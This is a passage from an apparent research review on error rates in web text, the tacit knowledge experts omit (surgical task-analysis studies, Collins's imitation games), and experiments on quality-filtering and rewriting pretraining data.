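| Content listings, such as catalogues and search results | 7.9% |
| Essays, profiles and similar non-fiction | 6.6% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| The other 14 types together | 23.1% |

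Product pages, listings, spam, fiction and poetry, legal notices and cut-off pages make up a quarter of the text. Most of that is irrelevant to an expert's work rather than false, although a page selling a miracle supplement may be both. If that quarter contains no false claims, more than two thirds of the rest would have to be wrong for most of the text to be wrong. The rest isn't all factual claims either, since personal blogs mostly relate experiences and opinions. Nobody seems to have measured what share of sentences on the web make factual claims.

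The audit supports the objection's claim that expert writing is scarce. Health accounts for 6.5 percent of the text, science and technology for 4.1 percent, and crime and law for 3.1 percent, and experts wrote only some of that. Expert interactions are probably most common in question-and-answer forums and comment sections, mixed in with everyone else's replies. But the collection is so large that even the 0.8 percent from question-and-answer forums is 1.6 billion tokens, which would take a person about 80,000 hours to read.

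Developers discard most of a crawl before training. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots and kept 23.6 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 72 percent of the documents, partly because the crawler saves the same page many times. Keeping only English documents halved what was left, and quality rules removed a third of the remainder. Those rules test features such as length, repetition and offensive words, so a fluent page of false medical advice passes them.

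They also had a small model grade every document's technical correctness on a five-point scale. Of 116 million documents about mathematics, at least 19.8 million, or 17 percent, received one of the top two grades. The share is probably higher, because that count includes only documents that also met other requirements, such as showing some reasoning.

### Clear factual errors in ordinary web text

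*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a project on choosing training data, provides the nearest thing to an error rate for pretraining text. It used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read 4.48 million documents from ClimbMix, a filtered collection of English web text. The model listed every checkable claim, such as a date, a name or a scientific event, that it classed as wrong with high confidence. Its instructions excluded opinions, vague generalisations and most statements that were once true.

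The model found no clear errors in 72 percent of the documents, and an average of 0.35 per document. The average ClimbMix document has 636 tokens, so that is about one clear error per 1,800 tokens. Even if the model missed four out of five errors, there would be about one per 360 tokens, or roughly one every dozen sentences.

Gemini may well have missed that many. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted realistic mistakes in Japanese newspaper articles and asked several models to find the wrong words. Even strong models did poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 52 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Gemini's task was different and in another language, but it too had to rely on what it had already learned. If it had learned the same misconception as the writer, it would not have flagged the error.

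### Health information

There are far more studies of online health information, and they give a much worse impression. *Physical Activity Misinformation on Social Media* (Thomas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of exercise advice. Twelve of them rated videos on a five-point scale of educational quality, and the typical scores were between 2 and 3, or generally poor to moderate.

However, these scales don't measure how much of the advice is false. A video that correctly demonstrates an exercise for a sprained ankle can lose points for leaving out risks and alternatives. One of the reviewed studies examined 234 posts about exercises to lose belly fat on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. All of them left out significant information, but only 11.5 percent showed before-and-after pictures of results that nobody could have achieved in the time stated.

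The share of false content also depends heavily on the topic and the definition. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier review in which estimates for health topics ranged from 0 to 98 percent. Of the 33 studies they reviewed, 20 covered videos on YouTube or TikTok, which are a poor guide to the health pages in a web crawl.

Two other kinds of figure are easy to mistake for error rates. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 251,326 claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers, who rated more than 75 percent of them false or misleading. Fact-checkers choose claims that look wrong and could do harm, so this percentage doesn't apply to ordinary text. The other kind comes from surveys of exposure, such as those combined in *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026), which ask people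 whether they have come across misinformation. Someone who saw one false post among a thousand can truthfully say yes, so these surveys don't measure how much of what people read is false.

### Programming answers, Wikipedia and newspapers

Programming has a more objective standard, because code can be compared with code that works. For the 2018 paper *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues checked about 218,000 posts on the programming site Stack Overflow against patterns from a large collection of published software, and found that 31 percent might misuse a software component in a way that could cause a crash or another fault. Some of these were probably harmless, since people often leave out safety checks to keep an example short. But a model that learned from them could leave the checks out of real programs.

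Programming answers also go out of date. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined answers that readers had called obsolete. More than half were probably already obsolete when posted, and only about a fifth were ever updated. The study doesn't measure what share of all answers is obsolete, but it suggests that even an accurate date on a page does little to help readers avoid outdated advice.

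The best-known comparison of Wikipedia with a reference work is from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts 42 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without saying which was which. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in *Britannica* (about three).

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, checked the English Wikipedia against itself, which requires no outside reference. They drew 700 individual facts at random, and an AI system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3 percent of the sample (plus or minus 1.7 points). For example, one article said a French nobleman received a title in 1515,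 while a table elsewhere dated the title's creation 23 years earlier.

If two statements contradict each other, usually only one is wrong, so these contradictions imply that fewer than 3.3 percent of the facts are false. But the search may have missed some contradictions, and it doesn't count errors that no other article contradicts. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, from 5.6 percent in mathematics to 17.7 percent in history. All are well above the overall rate, so they can't measure quite the same thing, and at most their order is informative.

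The evidence on newspapers is better for the kinds of errors they make than for how often they make them. Iwamoto and colleagues classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023. About 85 percent concerned a wrong word or number, such as Washington State instead of Oregon, or a price per barrel that should have been per gallon. Because the study covered only corrections, it doesn't show how many articles contained errors.

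### Errors in text by experts

Expert writing also needs to be checked for accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI search agent and human experts to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29 percent of the official answers to these questions. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and it probably isn't a gas.

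The 29 percent figure isn't the rate at which experts are wrong in their own fields, because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and every model is likely to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. If 5 percent of the submitted questions had wrong answers, and the models failed all of these but only 10 percent of the sound ones, about 34 percent of the surviving questions would have wrong answers.

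Published research has passed more checks, but it also contains many results that don't hold up. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97 percent of the original studies and 36 percent of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was false, since the repeat can also go wrong or the effect may appear only in some circumstances. Still, a model that treats each paper's claim as true would be overconfident about much of psychology.

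In *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) identified 363 articles from ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than the one it had replaced or than doing less. In 138, the results confirmed the practice. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, so 40 percent is too high an estimate for medicine as a whole.

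The oganesson answer and a reversed medical practice pose very different problems for a model. One specialist got the oganesson answer wrong, and plenty of chemists would have corrected it. But before the trial, most doctors who wrote about the medical practice would have recommended it, so voting, source labels and live correction would all preserve the mistake. A record of what happened to patients exposed the mistake. A model could learn from such records, but training it on more text of doctors' opinions would only make it more confident in the mistake.

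### Whether the errors are shared

An overall error rate doesn't show whether different writers make the same mistakes, but the existing surveys mostly find independent errors. In a larger set of Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 55 percent were disagreements about numbers, and in 42 percent of those the two numbers differed by one. Like most of the newspaper's mistakes, these look like slips that other writers would be unlikely to repeat.

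But these methods are bound to detect isolated slips more readily than widely shared misconceptions. If every Wikipedia article repeated the same misconception, a search for contradictions would miss it. Newspapers correct only the errors that somebody notices, and a model trained on web text is unreliable for checking beliefs that are common on the web.

Other studies show how errors come to be shared. In one that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 57 of 100 TikTok videos recommended matching types of exercise to the menstrual cycle, although researchers have not reached a consensus on this. The advice may turn out to be right, but the 57 videos are not independent opinions. In programming, people copy code directly. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Felix Fischer and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4 percent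 of them. Of those apps, 97.9 percent contained at least one insecure piece of this code. One person's mistake in an answer can therefore become the most common way to write that part of a program.

There is even less evidence on whether people write more about what they know, an assumption that both Cunningham's argument and the experiments on skill selection rely on. Testing it would require measuring a group of writers' knowledge of many subjects and counting what each had published on them. The surveys generally rate posts without measuring what the writers know. A study of 33 popular Brazilian fitness accounts on Instagram, another that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, gives some reason for doubt. The accounts had more than a million followers on average, but their posts scored below 39 percent for quality, and only 2.7 percent of the posts cited a source. This shows that accounts can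 attract a large audience without good information, but not that people who know more post less.

### Pages that language models write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a language model. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detection software's mistakes, partly by running it on pages from before 2022, when almost any detection had to be a false alarm.

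The machine-written share was 11.6 percent on the sites with the strongest links from the rest of the web, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal sites. It was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A training collection that goes back to 2013 contains less machine-written text than the latest crawl because most of the older pages predate the technology.

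Visokay and colleagues didn't measure whether these pages are accurate, and their count includes pages where a model only edited a person's text. Accuracy may matter less than the fact that a handful of models write so many pages, because the pages are likely to share errors. If copies of a model that always gives the most common answer replaced 24 of the hundred people who answered the hospital and nosebleed questions, the share of right answers to the hospital question would rise from 35 percent to about 51 percent. On the nosebleed question, it would fall to about 27 percent, while the share of answers advising people to tilt the head back would rise from 50 percent to 62 percent.

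The effect reverses if the model has learned the correct treatment for a nosebleed some other way. The right answer then gets about 51 percent and the misconception 38 percent, so the next model trained on this text would give good advice. Machine-written pages can therefore spread corrections as easily as mistakes, depending on what the models that wrote them had already learned.

### How far "most" is supported

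Clear factual errors appear to be a small minority of the claims in general web text of the kind developers train on, though much of that text is irrelevant to any expert's work. The claim that most of it is wrong has little support. Wikipedia's error rate seems to be a few percent of facts, and even the figure of 31 percent for programming examples includes many that would run. Most social media content on particular health topics may well be wrong, with estimates of up to 98 percent, and the same could be true of other subjects that attract more enthusiasts than experts.

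These surveys give no comparable error rate for law, finance, or ordinary written answers to medical questions, which are the fields where people would most like a model to be an expert. A useful survey would take a few hundred questions that patients or clients really ask, collect the answers to each from a web crawl, and have specialists record the share that are right and the most common wrong answer. It would also need to check the specialists' judgments against actual outcomes where these are known, because otherwise it would count the profession's own errors as correct.

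## Studies of what experts leave unsaid

A text can be free of errors and still leave out most of what its author knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so.

Other knowledge could easily be put into words, but nobody has written it down yet. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Many scientists built it from circuit diagrams and put the heavy capacitor on the bench, with a long lead running up to the electrode. Their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its arrangement, with the capacitor mounted upside down just above the electrode,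 and their lasers had a chance of working. The short lead had low inductance, so the current could change quickly, but people could copy the arrangement without understanding this. The explanation became widely known only later. A model could have learned about the lead from the later literature, but not from the early diagrams.

### Counting the steps that experts omit

Researchers can measure how much experts leave out by studying surgeons as they teach a procedure. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a trainee who only watched. The surgeons were asked to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An interviewer who had studied the films then questioned each surgeon closely about their decisions and the reasons for them, a method called cognitive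 task analysis. The interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, such as how hard one can push the scope without causing harm.

While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46 to 61 percent of the steps but explained *how* to do only 26 to 50 percent. They mentioned 25 to 43 percent of the decisions. All three were known as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues explain that years of practice make a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to the steps.

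The lists came from the same three surgeons, and one analyst compiled them, so other surgeons might have produced different ones. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reduced this problem by using three more surgeons to help establish the standard. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that opens the airway. On average, the surgeons who taught it omitted 51 percent of 27 actions, 71 percent of 14 items of clinical knowledge, and 73 percent of only five decisions.

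Medical writers often say that medical experts typically leave out about 70 percent of their decisions when they describe a task to novices. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives this figure, for example. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five had visual aids and instruments to hand, and one went through a cognitive task analysis. The four who relied on memory omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions.

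That study's 70 percent figure covers only the decisions in one operation, as four surgeons described it, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of expertise is missing from what experts write. The standard for scoring their descriptions appears to have been the protocol from the tenth surgeon's interview, which an eleventh surgeon approved. If so, a surgeon who would have done something differently may have been marked down for an omission.

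These studies also don't measure what experts are unable to say, because a step was listed only if some surgeon had eventually put it into words. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent when the interviewer prompted them, so prompting recovered many of the omitted steps. The studies also tested speech, some of it during an operation. A textbook author has time to revise and can ask colleagues to check the draft, so a textbook probably omits less. Unlike a reader, though, the trainees could watch the surgeon's hands.

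Prompted interviews are too slow to fill the gaps in much text. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for every hour of expertise. The builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules taken from specialists, had the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They interviewed specialists and turned the answers into code, a stage they came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Collins (2024) writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that the finished programs also lacked a person's sense of when it is right to break a rule, and that they went out of date unless somebody kept adding new rules.

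Language models learn from what specialists wrote for other purposes, so they don't depend on interviews. That doesn't settle how much of a specialist's ability anyone can pick up from language alone.

### Talking like an expert and doing the work

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has studied this question for decades, much of the time with Robert Evans. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its specialists do, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They think a person can acquire interactional expertise just by spending enough time in the specialists' conversations, and can then make technical judgements as good as theirs. But they write that "practice cannot be learned from conversation, only an understanding of practice".

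Their best example is Collins himself, who spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether its new instruments would work. Barish said that a small prototype had shown that the noise was low enough, and that the new instruments would get the rest of their sensitivity from their greater length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the full-sized version would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could add noise, although he regarded that as dull, hard engineering.

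Few outsiders could have asked that question. Yet Collins says in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he could not do a calculation, contribute to the physicists' papers or help to build the apparatus. To test the knowledge he did have, he used an imitation game, in which an outsider and a member of a group answer the same questions and other members try to tell which is which. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions for Collins and another physicist in the field. Of the nine physicists who read the answers, seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

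The rules helped him. Collins and Evans report that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious stylistic clues. But not everyone who had read about the field found the game easy. In 2015, after his contact with the physicists had declined, Collins answered eight new questions and this time recruited other people for comparison.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists (out of 32) | Marks from social scientists with no special knowledge |
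|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers had attended talks on gravitational waves and read popular articles about them, but they did hardly better than the social scientists. Collins had learned from years of conversation over coffee and dinner. Markers who didn't know the field could not distinguish its specialists from anyone else (last column), which matters for anyone who judges a language model by its answers.

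One of Collins's answers also showed that this kind of knowledge can go out of date. He thought the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape the gravitational effect of moving air. Physicists had accepted this view ten years earlier but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the conversations in which they changed their minds.

These games show that a person can learn a great deal of judgement through language without ever doing the work. That is encouraging for the claim about expert text when the expert's task is to give a judgement in words, as in peer review, but less so for surgery. Collins was also an adult who had lived in the physical world, so his success doesn't show what a learner could get from language alone. Collins and Evans describe their strongest claim, that a well-immersed outsider could match specialists in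 any test of language, as a bold conjecture.

### Why Collins doubts that text is enough

Collins argues in a 2024 paper that most of what people have written down is useless, wrong, conflicting or misleading, and that scientists cope by working in small groups whose members trust each other and know what to ignore. Language models are trained on the writing but, in his view, have not taken part in the conversations within these groups.

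Collins saw an example of this in 1996, when Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, published a paper claiming that gravitational waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that none of them had read it, because Weber's reputation had fallen so far that they didn't think it was worth reading. The text itself showed no sign of this, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening that a physics archive uses on new submissions. Physicists rarely publish the fact that they ignored a paper, so a model would find little about their verdict in print.

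Still, a model might produce a similar verdict based on where a paper appeared and who cited it. Collins and Thorne concede this, but object that such a rule would also exclude every radically new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild proposal if they respect the person who made it.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 language models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching doors then doubles the chance of winning the car. The variant is set after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. Ten people who answered the same question all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case it is better to keep the first door.

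The comparison slightly favors the people, because Collins and Thorne excluded four other replies, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original puzzle. Models from April 2025 are also a poor guide to current ones. Collins and Thorne expected later models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, but only because people would by then have written about it. Testing whether models have become better at reasoning would therefore require a new puzzle that nobody has discussed in print.

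Their explanation finds the fault in the sources rather than in the learning method. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and also finds the fault in the sources. If this is right, better records of what experts do and say should help.

### What a model can learn from unexplained work

The surgeons in the omission studies were giving explanations, but experts also write a lot without explaining anything. Programmers leave code and the results of running it, lawyers leave drafts with a colleague's changes, and doctors leave notes that later record how the patient fared. A reader can sometimes use these records to work out a step that no one stated.

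Chess offers the best evidence so far that models can recover what experts leave unsaid. The model that Jiao and colleagues studied represented threats that no player had described in its training data. No one seems to have tested whether language models can also recover the missing steps of practical procedures.

The colonoscopy list suggests that language models could recover some of what experts leave unsaid. If thousands of reports describe what the surgeon saw, whether the surgeon took a biopsy and what the laboratory found, a model could learn when a biopsy is worthwhile even if no surgeon ever explained it. It couldn't learn how hard to push from those reports, because that depends on the resistance the surgeon feels, which they don't record. A missing observation therefore does more harm than a missing explanation, and is also why a model couldn't learn from the notes of the doctor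 who sent pale patients to hospital.

Finished articles tend to leave out practical details and failed attempts. The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of a lead mattered or mention the lasers that had failed. Articles are still the best place to find knowledge that a field has settled, such as the later explanation, in terms of inductance, of why lead length mattered.

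Experts can reveal more in a dialogue with a novice, if the novice asks questions or reports what went wrong. The surgeons left out most of their decisions when talking to trainees, who only watched. Sullivan and colleagues remark that learners are often reluctant to ask for more, but the interviewer learned more from the surgeons by asking questions. When a beginner on a forum comes back to say that the advice didn't work, the expert has to find the missing step. Someone who had described a dead laser with its capacitor on the bench would probably have been told that the lead was too long. Corrections can help even when the expert doesn't explain them, since the models that Yu and colleagues trained learned to recover from mistakes by following a silent expert.

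Records of work in progress, such as laboratory notebooks and the revision history of a program, preserve failed attempts and the order of events but seldom give reasons. That matters least in programming, where most of what the expert acts on is already text, such as the code, the error message and the result of the next test. A log of someone fixing a program is nearly as complete as the record of a chess game. A surgeon's log could not be that complete, however carefully it was kept, because much of what a surgeon acts on is not text. Employers keep most records of work in progress private, and AI companies have begun to pay for them.

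Medical advice falls somewhere in between, depending on how the doctor gave it. When a patient types a question and a doctor types the answer, the exchange contains every observation behind the advice, because the doctor has nothing else to go on. This isn't true of a letter written after an in-person examination. But the typed exchange usually doesn't record whether the patient got better.

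## Experiments on filtering and rewriting training text

Developers can choose which pages a model trains on, although they can't make doctors write fuller notes. They rarely know who wrote a page in a web crawl, so they judge it by its text. Several research groups have measured how much choosing pages this way helps by training identical models on different selections of text.

### How a quality filter works

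A quality filter is a program that scores documents and keeps the better ones for pretraining. A typical one produced FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate more than 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of the web dataset FineWeb. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens in total.

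Researchers use the small model because running the large one on every page would take too much computation. The small model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Such small models copy the large model's ratings imperfectly. *Gaperon* (2025), a project on English and French models, trained its classifier on 500,000 rated documents and reports a score of 75 percent on a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages.

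Other filters use a reference set of good text instead of ratings. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that the developer trains a classifier to tell the reference set from the crawl. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose the classifier recognises only the type of page. If step-by-step explanations make up 2 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the crawl, they score 0.95. If forum replies make up 1 percent of both, they score 0.5. A developer who keeps only the top tenth of the crawl may then lose the forum replies, including any that doctors wrote.

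### The early comparisons

Experiments with Microsoft's phi models supported choosing training text carefully. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a sample of code files for their value to a student and trained a filter on the ratings. A model with 350 million parameters solved 12 percent of a set of programming problems after training on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. On filtered code it solved 18 percent after fewer than half as many training steps, and adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised this to 20 percent. The main model, phi-1, which had 1.3 billion parameters and a dataset of about 7 billion tokens, solved 51 percent, but only after fine-tuning on short exercises that closely resembled the test.

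In 2024, Penedo and colleagues applied the idea to general web text with FineWeb-Edu. They trained models of just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law and medicine, from 33 to 37 percent, and the score on a set of school science questions from 46 to 57 percent. Models trained on the filtered text also matched the MMLU results of two older web datasets with a tenth of the tokens, and therefore about a tenth of the computation.

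DataComp-LM, or DCLM, was a 2024 project that let researchers compare filters under fixed conditions. Its best filter kept the top 10 percent of pages that had passed simpler checks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages scored 64 percent on MMLU. That was 6.6 points more than MAP-Neo, an earlier open model, with 40 percent less computation. Unlike the phi and FineWeb-Edu results, this compares two whole projects, so the filter may not account for all of the difference.

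*From Data to Device* (2026) repeated the recipe with a German model of 2.7 billion parameters and also trained a version on the text that the filter rejected, which performed worst.

### A formula for data quality

In October 2025, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added quality to a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. Q is 1 for clean text and falls as the share of corrupted documents rises. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

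To estimate γ for language models, they trained a small model 63 times on between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted up to half of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. The best fit was β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Since these are nearly equal, the loss depends roughly on the product of D and Q, so a dataset with half its documents corrupted trains the model about as well as a clean dataset half its size. The corrupted documents therefore contributed almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact.

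Subramanyam and colleagues also suggest that cleaner text can make up for a smaller model. They used only one model size for each task, so their experiments don't test this.

In this formula more text can always compensate for bad text. That is reasonable for random tokens, but not for shared errors.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Strict filters discard up to 99 percent of a crawl, and developers are running short of new text. In *Recycling the Web* (June 2025), Nguyen, Li and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite pages that had passed basic checks. They prompted it to pretend to be the expert best suited to the page's purpose, plan an answer, and write an improved version. They kept the best tenth of the rewritten pages and mixed them with the best tenth of the originals. About 82 percent of the rewritten pages they kept came from originals that the filter would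 have discarded.

The table gives their results for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. The average is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Training text | Average over 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the original pages | 42.0 | 32.6% |
| Best tenth of twice as many original pages | 42.5 | 35.6% |
| Best tenth of the originals plus best tenth of the rewrites | 44.5 | 44.7% |

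The gain on the 22 tests was 1.0 points for models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 for models with 3 billion and 2.5 for models with 7 billion. So rewriting did at least as much as doubling the supply of web pages. But it took far more computation than training. Generating about 400 billion tokens took roughly 350,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while training the 7-billion-parameter model would take something like 5,000 by the usual rule of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this computation can be spread over many later models.

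Some of the rewritten text contains knowledge that the original page lacked. One original was nonsense that a spammer had built around the phrase "insert excel into onenote", and its rewrite was a clear guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into a note-taking program. A model trained on such rewrites learns partly from Llama, so the experiment doesn't show how much could be recovered from the original pages alone.

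Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (April 2026) that the format of the rewrite mattered more than the size of the model that wrote it. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten. Training on DCLM's filtered text gave a score of 13.8 on their 12 tests. Turning pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials beat that score, but imitating Wikipedia did not. With the mathematics format, the score was 15.3 when a model with 1 billion parameters did the rewriting and 14.8 when one with 27 billion did.

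A model with 500 million parameters scored 14.3 when trained on one of the best mixtures, which combined filtered text with rewritten tables. A model with 6.2 billion parameters trained on the filtered text alone scored 13.4. Both trained on 21 billion tokens, so the smaller model used about a twelfth of the computation. But 21 billion tokens is very little for the larger model, and many of the rewrites look like test questions. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing a closer match to the tests' format with better general training text.

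### Knowledge and reasoning

The study also shows which abilities filtering improves. It compared a model trained on pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 4 or 5 with one trained on pages it scored 0 or 1. The models' scores below are on the study's own scale, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Low-rated pages | High-rated pages |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 3.9 | 17.3 |
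| MMLU | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 23.9 | 34.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Everyday physical common sense | 6.3 | 5.7 |

High-rated pages helped most with school science and reading. They made little difference to mathematics and slightly lowered the scores on everyday situations.

Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, found a similar pattern when they cleaned text instead of selecting it. For each of eight categories of academic web pages, their system, DataEvolve, has one language model write cleaning instructions, another apply them to sample pages, and a third grade the results. It repeats this 30 times, starting each round from the best instructions so far. The best instructions mostly removed menus, advertisements and broken formatting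 and left the authors' text alone.

The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. Cleaning raised the average score over 18 tests from 40.2 to 44.1. Training on DCLM gave an average of 42.4, and training on FineWeb-Edu gave 36.5. The low average for FineWeb-Edu comes largely from three tests on which the model scored between 1 and 7 percent, perhaps because it didn't give answers in the expected form. Without those three tests, the gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7.

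Scores on MMLU rose from 27 to 46 percent after cleaning, and scores on a test based on medical licensing questions rose from 27 to 40 percent. Scores on a test of multi-step reasoning stayed at about 26 percent. Mi and colleagues conclude that the clutter had kept the models from learning the facts on the pages. But some of the improvement on MMLU may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests where the model trained on raw text had done little better than guessing, and the gain on TriviaQA, which is not multiple-choice, was only 1.3 points.

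A general filter for educational pages seems to add mostly school and textbook knowledge. The phi results are a partial exception, since writing a working program takes more than recall, but Gunasekar and colleagues chose text specifically to teach programming.

### What the filters count as quality

Most of these filters give higher scores to a particular style of writing. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model restyle 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia articles and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Between 6 and 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted, a large share for a filter that accepts only about a tenth of the text.

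The large model that supplies the ratings has the same problem. On 100 pages with especially big jumps in score, students who followed the same instructions gave ratings that averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This sample can't show how far off the model's ratings are on ordinary pages.

Filtering for "quality" can also mean selecting text that resembles a test. Nait Saada and colleagues got the best results on a set of school science questions when they used those questions as the reference set. Gowtham and colleagues compared four classifiers, and the best was one that favours pages resembling benchmark questions. It averaged 53.8 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for a DCLM-style classifier.

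None of these methods checks facts. Gowtham and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline does not verify the accuracy of the documents it keeps and may retain misinformation. Errors in official documents can pass such filters because the documents are well written even when they are wrong. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for mistakes that the European Union had later corrected in its own laws. For 95.5 percent of 2,082 testable corrections, one legal training dataset lacked the correction and still contained the error. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed something substantial, such as a figure or the authority responsible. At least 124 of these errors also appeared in FineWeb-2, a general web dataset.

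Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind. When a model settled on one version, it was the wrong one 45 percent of the time. The study doesn't show that the models learned those answers from these datasets. A correction in an official journal is the sort of expert text that should help, but a filter that scores each page separately cannot connect it to the law it corrects.

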